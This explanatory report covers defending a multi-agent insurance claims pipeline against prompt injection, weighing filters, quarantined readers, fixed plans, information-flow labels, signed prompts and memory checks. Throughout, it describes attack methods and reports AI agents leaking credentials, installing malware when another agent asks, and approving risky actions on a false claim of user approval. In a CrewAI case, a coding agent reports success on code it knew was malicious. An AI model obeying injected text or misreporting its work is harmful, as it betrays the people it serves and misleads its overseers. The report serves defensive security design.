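The obvious defence is a filter, a program that inspects incoming text and blocks whatever looks like an attack. Most modern filters are themselves language models or smaller classifiers. They have three weaknesses: models take in instructions and data through one channel, detection is statistical, and attackers can try again.

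In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explained the first weakness, prompt injection, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. He had noticed that many experienced web-security specialists assumed the two attacks were alike. Sending commands and data separately prevents SQL injection, but this does not work for prompt injection because a language model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far. He therefore thinks developers may never fully eliminate prompt injection.

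He proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A designer should assume that an attacker whose text reaches the model can use any tool the model can call, and should limit those tools with ordinary software. If the remaining risk is too high, the task may not suit a language model. He is particularly wary of products whose sellers claim to "stop" prompt injection, and of lists of forbidden phrases, which an attacker can get around by rewording an instruction in endless ways.

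Filters reduce the number of successful attacks. VentureBeat reported that two of Meta's tools, a classifier and a program that audits an agent's behaviour, together cut attack success from 17.6% to 1.75% on AgentDojo, a public benchmark that plants injections in simulated office tasks. Anthropic measured attack success against its browser extension at 8.0% with the model Claude Opus 4.5 alone, 7.6% with its older safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. Anthropic's figures are the share of individual attacks that succeeded, and the test allowed an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each environment. The benefit can be smaller when measured by whether any attempt succeeds. For Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface, VentureBeat reported a success rate by the 200th attempt of 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

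Filters also stop honest messages. Suppose one email in 1,000 is hostile, and the filter catches 90% of hostile emails but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Of every 1,000 emails, it will flag about eleven, ten of them honest. If the insurer makes the filter stricter, more policyholders with burst pipes will wait for a person to release their claims. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) met this trade-off in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, when they used two models to look for fake cookie notices in web advertisements. With narrow instructions, the models missed other kinds of attack, but with broader ones they interrupted too many harmless tasks.

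More generally, *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) showed that stronger attacks, adapted to the defence they face, get past published defences against prompt injection.

A filter is still worth having in front of A and C, and on the results of B's database queries. Anthropic recommends inspecting tool results as rigorously as web pages, before they enter the model's context. Inspecting them afterwards may be too late, because the log of a successful attack can contain only an authorised call.

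### Resistance rates and repeated attempts

The best objection to these checks is that models now resist most attacks without help. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios against Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026. On a broader benchmark of 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, TechFeed gives the model's failure rate as 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% for fifteen. That benchmark, built with the security firm Gray Swan and the British and American government AI institutes, replaced an older one on which Claude models had scored almost perfectly, so results from the two are not comparable.

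The claims pipeline mainly faces indirect prompt injections, which succeed far more often than direct ones, according to OpenAI's figures. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in August, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones. Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026) gives OpenAI's October results for its successor, which failed on 0.01% of direct attacks and 2.87% of indirect ones.

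An attacker can try more than once, so a low success rate per attempt is not reassuring on its own. For Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic reported success on roughly 0.1% of single attempts and around 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts, on the older benchmark. If attempts were independent and each succeeded with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.001 and n = 100, that is about 9.5%, well above the reported figure.

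| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted if independent | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 100 | 99.2% | 63% |
| Opus 4.7, older benchmark | about 0.1% | 100 | 9.5% | 5–6% |
| Opus 4.8, newer benchmark | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Opus 5, newer benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

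The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Every reported rate is below the predicted one. Rounding could explain the gap for Opus 4.7, since a true rate of 0.06% per attempt would give 5.8% after 100 attempts, but it cannot explain a reported rate of 63% where the prediction is 99.2%.

Independence means that every attempt has the same chance of success and that a failure carries no information about the next attempt. Real attempts break this assumption because an attacker can learn from failures, which raises the chance of later success, and because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others, and repeating an attack that cannot work achieves nothing. If 90 of 100 scenarios are immune and attacks on the other ten have a 1% chance of success per attempt, the average success rate for one attempt is 0.1%. After 100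 attempts on each scenario, attacks on each of the ten weak ones have a 63% chance of having succeeded at least once, so the overall rate is 6.3%, close to the figure for Opus 4.7.

The insurer cannot tell from a benchmark average whether its claims pipeline resembles the 90 scenarios or the ten, and an attacker can look for the weak ones.

Successful attacks are also getting easier to find. OpenAI reported that GPT-Red, its automated attacker, found a successful attack on the older model GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. The scenarios came from the public competition that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe. David C advises logging failed tool calls because an attacker will probably need several tries to refine an attack. That helps if the attacker makes those tries on the insurer's system, but an attacker who knows which model the insurer uses can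 practise on a private copy of the set-up and then send a single email.

Attacks on the newest models succeed less often, but some still do. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of long business tasks from the security company PromptArmor, includes successful attacks on leading models from every provider, among them Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The insurer might accept that risk for a summary that a person will read anyway, but for a payment it needs a defence that still works when the model has been fooled.

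### A reader without tools

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the model itself will remain vulnerable. Its guiding rule is that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, the system must make it impossible for that text to trigger a consequential action. The paper describes six designs that apply this rule, all of which limit the agent's ability to solve arbitrary tasks.

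One is the dual-LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023. It splits the work between a privileged model, which has tools but never sees untrusted text, and a quarantined model, which reads untrusted text but has no tools. Ordinary software carries values between them. If the insurer used the pattern to acknowledge claims, it would work like this:

1. The privileged model receives the task of acknowledging a new claim. It does not see the claimant's email.
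2. It asks for the item the claimant says was damaged.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns "kitchen ceiling". The software stores those words under the label $ITEM and informs the privileged model only that $ITEM exists.
4. The privileged model writes a call to the email tool, addressed to the customer on file, with the text "We have received your claim for $ITEM."
5. The software replaces $ITEM with the stored words and sends the message.

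An instruction in the claimant's email can still take over the quarantined model. The model might then return a paragraph with a fraudulent link instead of "kitchen ceiling", and the insurer would send that paragraph under its own name. But the attacker cannot choose a different tool or recipient, because the model that chooses them never reads the email. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues similarly warn that when an assistant drafts email replies, a quarantined model with access to private data can hide some of that data in a draft or include a new injection aimed at whoever reads the reply.

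A stricter version limits the reader's output to a number, a yes or no, or a choice from a list. The system can also use a separate reader for each document, so that a hostile invoice affects only its own result.

### A plan fixed before reading

Another of the six designs, plan-then-execute, limits when outside text can have an effect by having the agent list its actions while its context contains only the user's request. The agent then carries them out in that order. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant asked to send today's schedule to the user's boss. Its plan is to read the calendar and email the result to a named address. A hostile calendar entry cannot add a step or change the address, but it can rewrite the whole body of the email.

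Foerster and colleagues distinguish control-flow integrity from data-flow security. Control-flow integrity means that untrusted text cannot change which actions run, in what order or under what conditions. Data-flow security means that such text cannot manipulate the values those actions use, or the values that decide which branch of a plan to follow. A fixed plan provides only control-flow integrity. In the claims pipeline, a plan to check cover, assess the price and then pay would prevent an email from making the pipeline skip the cover check, but not from introducing a false price.

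### Labels that follow each value

Information-flow control, which dates from the 1970s, attaches a label to every piece of data that records how far to trust it and who may read it. When a program combines several pieces, the result takes the most restrictive of their labels. For example, the sum of a trusted figure and an untrusted one is untrusted.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes a policy that checks the labels when an agent calls a tool. The policy sets a limit for the call as a whole and for each value in it, and the call goes ahead only if every label is within its limit. For consequential actions, the policy can require that no untrusted text influenced the decision to act. For actions that send data out, it can require that every recipient have permission to read the data. Under the second rule, C could not put a customer's name into a web search,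 because the search company does not have permission to read it.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich (2025), combines all three defences in a system called CaMeL. A privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. A custom interpreter runs the program, and a quarantined model without tools processes any untrusted text. The interpreter tracks where each value came from and checks the policy before every tool call. If an attacker's document changes the address to which a confidential file will be sent, the interpreter can trace the new address to that document and block the transfer.

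Labels have a practical problem called label creep. Anything in a language model's context can affect its output, so the cautious choice is to give the output the labels of everything the model has read. Once O has read one sentence from a claimant, every instruction it writes counts as untrusted, including the instruction to pay. The quarantined reader helps because it keeps such sentences out of the planner's context.

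*Sightline* (2026) instead estimates which inputs influenced an output and drops the labels of the rest. On AgentDojo, it removed significantly more label creep than six of seven competing methods and let no attack through a policy against untrusted influence. But it kept the necessary labels in almost all, but not all, attack cases, so it brings back some of the statistical uncertainty that labels were meant to avoid.

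### Test results and the cost in completed tasks

According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL eliminated nearly all attacks on AgentDojo with comparable task performance. A smaller test in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) compared a warning to the model with a rule enforced in software. An agent that was only told in its prompt not to leak data leaked it in all five trials. When software blocked any email sent after both untrusted input and sensitive data had entered the agent's context, all five attacks failed, and the agent still completed its legitimate task every time.

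AgentDojo is now too easy to show which of two good defences is better. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) compares CaMeL with a newer system on the part of the benchmark that simulates the messaging service Slack. Every model tested resisted all 105 attacks in both systems, even with the policies switched off. The newer system is interesting because it lets a model keep using tools after reading untrusted text, but restricts which calls it may then make. David C recommends a similar rule, that a model's privileges should drop to those of the person whose text it is processing. He credits the rule to an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista.

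Foerster and colleagues measured how much isolation reduces task completion on much harder tasks. Their agents operated ordinary desktop programs by looking at the screen and clicking, and the planning model had to write the whole plan without seeing the screen. Plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five calls and four branches on AgentDojo. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do undefended, the CaMeL-based version completed 31 (28%) at the first attempt and 62 (57%) when any of five plans could succeed. The lower figure is the relevant one for systems that cannot try several plans and keep the best result, such as those that make payments.

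The isolated version used 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent. A version based on FIDES, a related Microsoft system that calls the planner again after each step, used 29.6 times as many. The claims pipeline has five agents and clearly defined tools, which makes it closer to AgentDojo than to a desktop, so its losses should be smaller.

CaMeL's guarantees also depend on its interpreter. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that features inherited from Python, such as variables that can change type during a run, make programs hard to analyse in advance and prevent strong guarantees about information flow. It suggests a purpose-built language whose type system includes the labels.

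### Rebuilding the intake agent

Agent A already has no tools, so it is halfway to being a quarantined reader. What it lacks is a limit on its output, which the four-field form that helped the pipeline pass the Rule of Two can supply. The insurer could build the rest of A around it:

1. A conventional program separates each email from its attachments.
2. It starts a fresh copy of A for each document, with no memory of other claims.
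3. Each copy fills in the form, and the program rejects impossible entries, such as a date in the future.
4. The program compares the forms from the email and the invoice, and sends any mismatch to a claims handler.
5. It labels every value as coming from the claimant and stores the original text where people can open it but agents cannot.

A hidden note in an invoice could still make a copy of A report £4,900 instead of £1,840, but a dishonest claimant could get the same result by typing £4,900 on the invoice. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues make the same point about a file that tricks a reader into classing it as an invoice, since its author could have supplied an invoice instead. Injection gives the claimant no more power than an ordinary lie would, so the insurer still has to determine whether the claim is true, as it would with any claim.

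The labels protect some parts of the payment better than others. Requiring the bank account number to come from the customer database stops any account number in an email from reaching the payment tool. The same rule for the amount would stop every payment, because the claimant is always the first source of the repair cost. The insurer therefore needs a step that can upgrade the amount's label, such as a call to the plumber or approval by a claims handler. The label can prevent D from paying the £1,840 until that step has taken place, although it cannot show that the amount is correct.

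The form also leaves out a great deal that a claimant may mention, such as being in hospital or a second pipe starting to leak. A needs at least one more field, a yes-or-no box for whether the claim contains anything the form cannot express. A "yes" sends the claim to a person.

### When the claim must decide the next step

Suppose a claimant writes that the water came from the flat above, that the neighbour's insurer has accepted liability, and that the damaged ceiling may contain asbestos. The claimant's insurer should next contact the neighbour's insurer and send a surveyor rather than price a repair, but it can only know this from the claimant's text. Planning the next steps without using that text is secure but leads to the claim being mishandled.

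The insurer can write the branches in advance. Its plan might allow five next steps: assess the price, hold the claim, contact another insurer, send a surveyor or pass the claim to a person. A reads the email and chooses from the list. The email's text can now influence which step A chooses, but it cannot add a step the insurer did not approve. Foerster and colleagues found that many computer tasks that seemed to need constant observation could be handled this way if the plan covered enough situations.

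They also found the weakness, which they call branch steering. In their tests, a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement led the agent to click through to the attacker's site. Dismissing a cookie notice was a legitimate branch of the plan, and the attacker only triggered it in the wrong place. They tried two extra checks, comparing the screen with the page's underlying code and asking a second model, but neither stopped all such attacks. A claimant could likewise describe a suspicious loss so that A chooses the branch with the fewest checks.

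The insurer should restrict some branches more than others. A claimant's text can freely select the branches that put her claim on hold or order a survey, because she is entitled to pause her own claim and a survey triggered by false text does little harm. A branch that skips a check or brings a payment closer should depend on something she did not write, such as confirmation from the other insurer through a contact address already on file. This applies David C's rule about privileges to the choice of next step. The insurer also needs to limit how often each branch runs, because someone could still waste surveyors' time by sending them to a hundred undamaged kitchens.

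Branches written in advance fail when the document itself sets out the procedure. A surveyor's report might call for three weeks of drying, a moisture test, and new joists only if the reading is above a certain level. Foerster and colleagues acknowledge that both CaMeL and FIDES have fundamental difficulty with such tasks. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists the legitimate need to follow outside documents as an open problem in information-flow control. It requires that a policy authorise any exception and that checks continue while the agent runs. The insurer could let an agent turn the report into a proposed plan, using only actions that a surveyor has authority to order, and have a claims handler approve it before any step runs. If the insurer has never dealt with the surveyor, a person should write the plan.

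## System prompts and other standing instructions

The insurer also has to protect the instructions it writes itself. An attacker who can change or override an agent's system prompt can affect every claim the agent handles, whereas a planted web page affects only the claims for which C reads it. Other text, such as a tool's description or a note saved from an earlier claim, can play the same role even if no one calls it a prompt.

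### The same limit in two places

Suppose D's system prompt includes the rule "never pay more than £5,000". O, misled by a claimant's text, instructs D to pay £6,200 under a supposed new limit for flood damage. D's model generates its next output from both the rule and O's instruction. The rule makes a refusal much more likely, but the model could still output a request to pay £6,200. Anthropic says that system prompts, classifiers and training shape what an agent "tends to do", not what it is capable of doing.

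If the payment service enforces the same limit, no wording can change the result, because the service does not read D's reasons. The engineers still have to make the check add up everything paid on the claim, because checking each payment separately would let two payments of £3,100 through.

The rule in the prompt is still worth having because it lets D stop early and pass the claim to a person with an explanation. It also makes the check in the payment service more informative, because if a request above £5,000 reaches the service, D has failed to follow its prompt and someone should find out why.

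### The instruction hierarchy

Developers train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which the system prompt outranks the user's messages, and the user's messages outrank tool results such as web pages and files. In D's context, the insurer's prompt has system rank, O's instruction has user rank and the payment tool's replies have tool rank.

The ranking depends on where text appears, not on who wrote it. During an internal security exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prompt into Claude Code, the company's coding tool. Along with routine steps, the prompt included an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. The prompt had the user's rank because the employee had entered it, and Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 runs.

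*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) measured how reliably models follow the hierarchy when the ranks are clear. The researchers wrote 2,323 scenarios in which a lower-ranked instruction conflicts with a higher-ranked requirement, and ran each five times on 32 model configurations. In some scenarios, a user asks for something the system prompt forbids, while in others the user sets an ordinary task and a tool result contains the conflicting instruction. The table gives the share of conflicts in which the model followed the higher-ranked requirement, averaged across requirement types.

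| Model | System prompt against user | User against tool result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 (medium reasoning) | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100.0% |
| Grok 4.20 (reasoning) | 92.7% | 61.2% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4% | 5.4% |
| Average of all 32 | 84.6% | 69.6% |

Grok's results show that a good score in one column does not guarantee a good score in the other. The models could generally do the underlying tasks, averaging more than 96% in 365 control scenarios without a conflict.

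How often models comply also depends on the type of requirement. The closest match to D's payment limit is a system prompt that restricts the values an agent may pass to a tool. Models obeyed such restrictions 91.5% of the time on average, and GPT 5.4 always did. At the average rate, an attacker who got O to send D 200 instructions above the limit could expect D to attempt about 17 of the payments. C has a different weakness, because models resisted only 45.4% of the time when a tool result told them to misreport the information in it. The conflicting instructions came from fixed templates, so an attacker who adapts might succeed more often. Models released since the study in July may resist more often.

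Stronger wording in the system prompt helps some models. A detailed warning about instructions in tool results raised average compliance from 63.4% to 76.2%. Grok 4.20 improved from 31.0% to 88.9%, but Qwen 3 235B barely changed. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark, IHEval (2025), in which stating the hierarchy in the prompt brought little benefit. The insurer therefore has to test any warning on the model it uses.

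### Leaked prompts

Many developers add a line to the system prompt telling the model to keep the prompt secret. Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026), in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, tested how well this works on 363 models available through one online service. They put a random 16-character code in each system prompt and instructed the model never to reveal it. An AI agent, guided by a researcher, then tried to obtain the code through ordinary user messages. It succeeded with 296 models and failed with 50. The other 17 could not be tested, for example because they produced only audio.

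A success shows that the model followed a user's request over its system prompt at least once, but the same model might not reveal a bank password as readily, since a secret with an obvious meaning may trigger other safeguards. The 50 remaining models may also be vulnerable to untested methods.

Deployed products also leak their system prompts. Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, tested 200 applications on each of six commercial platforms. Between 81% and 93.5% of the applications on each platform revealed their prompts, and about 52% of those that did had instructions not to. Most of the leaked prompts contained only the application's working rules, but 1.6%, or about 17, exposed access secrets. In one popular travel planner, the developer had put the key for a paid map service in the prompt, so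 anyone who extracted it could run up charges.

Both studies tested systems that an attacker could talk to directly. The claims pipeline has fewer routes for a leak, but an agent's prompt could still get out through an acknowledgement email or one of C's web searches. The insurer should write each prompt as if claimants will read it. The payment system key belongs in the program that runs D's tools, because that program can use the key without putting it in D's context.

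Some rules lose value when they leak, even though they contain no password. If O's prompt says that claims under £1,000 skip human review, a dishonest claimant who learns this will ask for £990. The insurer can keep the threshold but have a program outside the agents randomly select claims below it for review. Knowing the rule then no longer guarantees an unreviewed payment.

### Unauthorised edits and conflicting prompts

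Anyone who can edit D's system prompt can give D new rules at the highest rank in its context. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies recommend cryptographic integrity checks on task definitions, signatures on authorised instructions, and a comparison of an agent's active objectives with an approved baseline before it acts. They also want operators to be able to return to an earlier version. The insurer could put this into practice as follows:

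1. Engineers keep all five prompts in a version-control system, which records who changed what and when.
2. A second person reviews each change, and the engineers test it on past claims, including hostile ones.
3. A release system signs the approved text with a key that the engineers' everyday accounts and the agents cannot use.
4. Before starting an agent, the surrounding program checks the signature and compares the prompt with the current approved version. If they differ, the agent does not start.
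5. The program records the prompt version with every claim, so the insurer can find the affected claims if a version turns out to be faulty.

An old prompt keeps its valid signature, so without the comparison in step 4, an attacker could bring back a version that the insurer had withdrawn.

A signature shows that someone approved the prompt, but the prompt may still not work. McCauley and colleagues found that adding a scripted refusal to a strict rule reduced DeepSeek V3.1's score from 88.6% to 41.1%. Part of the fall may come from the scoring, since the model then had to both follow the rule and give the scripted refusal. Still, a change that a reviewer would probably consider an improvement made the model less likely to do everything its prompt required. The insurer should repeat the tests when it changes models too, because a new model can respond differently to the same prompt.

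Prompts that work well separately can also conflict. Suppose O's system prompt requires it to settle small claims the same day, while D's requires it to hold any payment to a recently changed bank account until a person confirms the change. If O orders a payment to such an account, D holds the money because its system prompt outranks O's order. D's reply reaches O as a tool result, which ranks below the same-day requirement in O's system prompt. O may then repeat the order or look for another way to pay, so the agents work against each other even though each has followed the hierarchy in its own context.

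One possible solution is to rank every instruction across the whole system. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on 853 tasks with conflicting instructions at up to 12 numbered levels. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, completed 42.7% of the tasks. The scoring was strict, since one broken instruction failed the whole task. But accuracy on the coding tasks also fell as the researchers added levels and conflicts without changing the number of instructions to follow. GPT-5.4's accuracy on those tasks ranged from 15.5% without reasoning to 60.9% at its highest reasoning setting.

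For now, the insurer should settle such conflicts before the agents encounter them. Its staff can review all five prompts as one document, decide that the hold on changed accounts takes priority, write that into O's prompt as well as D's, and have the payment service enforce it.

### When the orchestrator writes the prompt

Signing works for prompts that people write in advance. But many orchestrators also write instructions for other agents at run time, after reading outside text. In the claims pipeline, D receives O's message with user rank, although some of it may come from the claimant.

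He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Gets Root*, studied this change of rank in six coding products, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. They planted hostile text in project files and set 13 harmful goals, such as stealing a password or deleting a database. They first tried three known kinds of attack in which the text kept its low rank as a tool result. None of these achieved any goal on Claude Code, Codex or Kimi, and the most successful achieved seven, on Gemini CLI. When the main agent instead passed the hostile task to a sub-agent, which received it as a user message, the attacks achieved all 13 goals on all six products.

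In one comparison, a model refused to start a program with an obvious back door when it found the request in a file, but complied when the same request was delegated to it as a task.

Three of the products can use a second model to review each action before it runs, but the attacks still achieved every goal on all three. In one case, the reviewing model rated an action as high risk but allowed it on the grounds that "the user explicitly approved this exact action". No user had approved it; the reviewer had relied on the same misleading label as the sub-agent.

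This is a form of trust escalation, in which an agent treats text as more trustworthy because another agent in the same system passed it on. Anthropic warns of the same problem in the reverse direction, where a main agent trusts a sub-agent's report more than the web page it is based on because the report came from "us".

If O's message to D carries the insurer's full authority just because O belongs to the insurer, the design repeats the mistake behind these attacks. Information-flow control would give the message no more authority than the least trusted text in O's context. But every claim begins with a stranger's email, so the low-trust label would spread to every message about a claim (label creep) and stop D from acting on any claim.

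The insurer can avoid this by separating the command from the details. Its staff write and sign a short list of task definitions, one of which tells D to pay the approved amount for a claim into the account on file. O chooses a definition and supplies the claim number. The surrounding program checks the signature, places the insurer's wording in D's context with user rank and adds O's values as data. As with A's list of next steps, a hostile email might still lead O to choose the wrong task or claim, but it cannot add a task to the list. The payment service separately checks whether the payment is allowed.

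This approach gives up some of the flexibility that people use orchestrators for. A coding agent often has to invent tasks that nobody could list in advance. A sub-agent working from such an improvised prompt should start with only the permissions the operator would give to the least trusted source that contributed to that prompt. Any reviewer should look for the user's approval in a record of what the user actually entered, stored where no agent can write.

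### Tool descriptions and project settings

An agent chooses tools partly by their descriptions, which the tools' makers usually write. The descriptions stay in its context while it works, so a sentence in one of them can act as a standing instruction. The six agencies warn that models choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often, and recommend a standard format without persuasive language. A one-time review is not enough for a tool that runs on a supplier's servers, because the supplier can change it after approval. Apart from vetting the tool itself, the insurer can add its own approved copy of each description to the signed baseline, give agents only that copy and review any change in the supplier's version.

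Coding agents also load instructions from the project folder, and the same file can rank differently in different products. He et al. found that a file named AGENTS.md has the same rank as the user's messages in Codex but a higher rank in Kimi and OpenCode. A company that switches products could therefore give an outsider's text more authority even if the file stays the same.

Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of attacks on Claude Code that ran before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, a developer downloaded someone else's project to review it. Claude Code read the project's settings at startup and ran a command in them before asking whether the developer trusted the folder. Anthropic now delays reading and running such settings until the user agrees. The insurer similarly needs to keep the place where A's program saves claimants' attachments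 separate from any folder where an agent looks for its configuration.

### Memory that returns in later sessions

Some agents save notes and reload them in later sessions, which exposes them to memory poisoning. A poisoned note has to be saved only once to affect later sessions that load it, whereas a planted web page has an effect only when it is in the agent's context. Scheduled tasks carry a similar risk because the surrounding program may later deliver saved text to the agent as a user's message.

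Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, tested memory poisoning on simulated office assistants. They combined five memory designs with four models and gave each assistant the memories of an ordinary working week. An attacker then sent one email or calendar invitation containing false information, such as a new address for a colleague. Later, the user made a harmless request related to that information. Across 16 scenarios, each run five times, the assistants stored the false information about 98% of the time, and it changed their later behaviour about 60% of the time.

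Existing injection detectors did poorly when the messages stated false facts or made polite requests instead of giving orders. One detector caught none of them. Another method, which asked a ChatGPT model to look for injections, caught 85% of the orders but only 6% of the polite requests.

Torres and colleagues then added two checks. Before the assistant saved a note, one model scored it on points such as its source and whether it could change the assistant's behaviour. A fixed formula rejected notes with low scores, and a second model looked for signs that the first had been manipulated. When the assistant later retrieved notes, the second check removed any that contained orders or unverifiable claims from untrusted sources.

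The strictest version of the saving check let through an average of 15% of the poisoned notes with three of the models, but 77% with the small Llama model. With both checks, attacks succeeded less than 12% of the time with the first three models and 20% with Llama. The assistants lost little accuracy on ordinary tasks. However, the attackers did not know about the defence. An attacker who did could tailor messages to the scoring.

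How an agent loads its memory may matter as much as the checks. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) ran 3,240 test cases on two agent systems, OpenClaw and Hermes, with the same model in both. Hermes saves notes more freely and copies its memory into the system prompt at the start of each session. OpenClaw searches its memory only when the agent calls a search tool.

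| | OpenClaw | Hermes |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile material reached memory | 34.25% | 66.67% |
| Stored material affected a later session | 17.40% | 64.70% |

Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes. Because the systems differ in several ways, it is unclear how much of the gap comes from loading notes into the system prompt. Dash and colleagues recommend narrow rules about what an agent may save, and a record of where each note came from. However, *MemPoison* (2026) reports that no single family of defences covered every stage of an attack. In a test on agents that handle health records, *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) found that a trust threshold could block every note if it was too strict and miss subtle attacks if it was too loose.

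The insurer can avoid most of this problem by giving its agents no memory between claims. Only C has much use for memory, which would save it from looking up the same repair prices every day. Suppose C saves a note that kitchen ceilings usually cost £4,900 to repair. The note contains no instruction for a detector to find, and it could inflate every similar claim until someone notices. If the insurer wants to reuse prices, a conventional program can store each one with its source and an expiry date, and an employee can check it before C uses it again. The program should then give C the price as data, outside the system prompt.

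## Checking each agent's output before others use it

D never reads the web pages that C reads. It acts on an instruction that O writes after reading C's answer. A planted page can therefore cost the insurer money only if one agent turns it into a message and another agent acts on that message. The insurer has to decide how much weight to give each agent's output, and what should check that output before another agent uses it.

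### An output is only as trustworthy as its worst source

Nobody can mark one sentence of C's answer as coming from the system prompt and the next as coming from a web page, because the model produced both from the same input. The labelling rule of information-flow control therefore applies to messages between agents too: an output deserves no more trust than the least trusted text the agent has read. If t(x) is the level of trust in a text x, and an agent's context contains the texts x₁ to xₙ, its output y satisfies

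t(y) ≤ min(t(x₁), …, t(xₙ)).

Suppose the insurer assigns level 3 to its own signed instructions, level 2 to its database, level 1 to claimants' emails and level 0 to unknown web pages. C's system prompt is at level 3, but C also reads unknown web pages, so its answer is at level 0. Once O has read that answer, O's instruction to D is also at level 0. Passing information through more agents can lower its level but never raise it.

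Encryption and signatures do not change the result, because the dishonest claimant does not need to forge or alter any message. O really did send the instruction, and the claimant's planted price page shaped it. Encryption keeps outsiders from reading a message in transit, and a signature shows that O sent it and that nobody has altered it since. Both are still worth having, because attackers can also interfere with messages in transit, a threat that *To trust or not to trust* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) lists among the known weaknesses of multi-agent systems.

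A value can be trusted again if a source other than the text confirms it. For example, the insurer can rely on an account number in an email if a program finds that it matches the one in the customer database. A second agent that reads the same email and repeats the number gives the insurer no further reason to trust it.

Trust escalation breaks this rule because an agent trusts a text more when another agent has passed it on. Anthropic describes a trade-off. A sub-agent can protect the main agent by returning structured facts instead of raw text, as a quarantined reader does. But if the main agent trusts those facts more than ordinary tool results, an attacker who gets a sentence past the sub-agent also gains that higher trust for it.

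The insurer can keep the benefit by basing trust in a message on what a program has checked about it, regardless of which agent sent it. If the program lets C return only two whole numbers to O, the answer can't contain instructions, but the check gives no evidence that the numbers are correct.

### Attacks that arrive through another agent

Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, showed how an attacker can use one agent's report to redirect a whole system. They tested three open-source frameworks (AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT) with two OpenAI models and two Google models from 2024. They distinguish between data, such as the contents of a file, and metadata, such as status reports and error messages, which the orchestrator uses to decide the next step. They planted text that imitated an error message. The agent that read it reported the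 error, and the orchestrator sent the supposed fix to an agent that could run programs.

When the text was on a web page, the attacker's code ran in 45% to 64% of attempts, averaged across models, depending on the framework and its method of choosing the next agent. Averaging the rates for individual models in the same results gives somewhat higher figures, from about 49% to 77%. Earlier kinds of indirect injection, which target a single agent, succeeded at most 1% of the time. Triedman and colleagues conclude that sub-agents were in effect "laundering" the attacker's requests into trusted reports.

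In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent recognised the code as malicious and wrote warnings into it, but reported success to the orchestrator, which then ordered the agent to run the code. The insurer can avoid this kind of failure by not letting agents describe their own errors in free text. If A cannot open an attachment, the program around A already registers the failure and can send O a fixed error code.

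In *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025), Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues tested whether a model that refuses a harmful command will carry it out when another agent requests it. In their multi-agent test, the first agent answered questions from a set of documents, one of which contained a hidden request to install malware. This agent could call on a second agent with access to the computer's command line. People cite both 82.4% and 100% as the result because the paper has changed. The percentages below are the shares of models that installed the malware.

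| | First version | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| Models tested | 17 | 18 |
| Attack prompts tried | 1 | 6 |
| Direct request | 41.2% | 94.4% |
| Request hidden in a document | 52.9% | 83.3% |
| Request from another agent | 82.4% | 100% |

The current version counts a model as vulnerable if any of the six prompts worked. The first version used a single prompt, which appears to match the combination that succeeded least often in the later direct test. The lower figures therefore measure the effect of one rather weak attempt, while the higher ones reflect an attacker who tries several wordings.

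The revision weakens the paper's best-known claim, that models are more likely to obey other agents than people. In the first version, twice as many models obeyed another agent as obeyed a direct request. In the current version, the difference is one model out of 18. The gap between agents and documents is clearer. The best prompt worked on all 18 models when another agent sent it, but on only 14 when it was hidden in a document.

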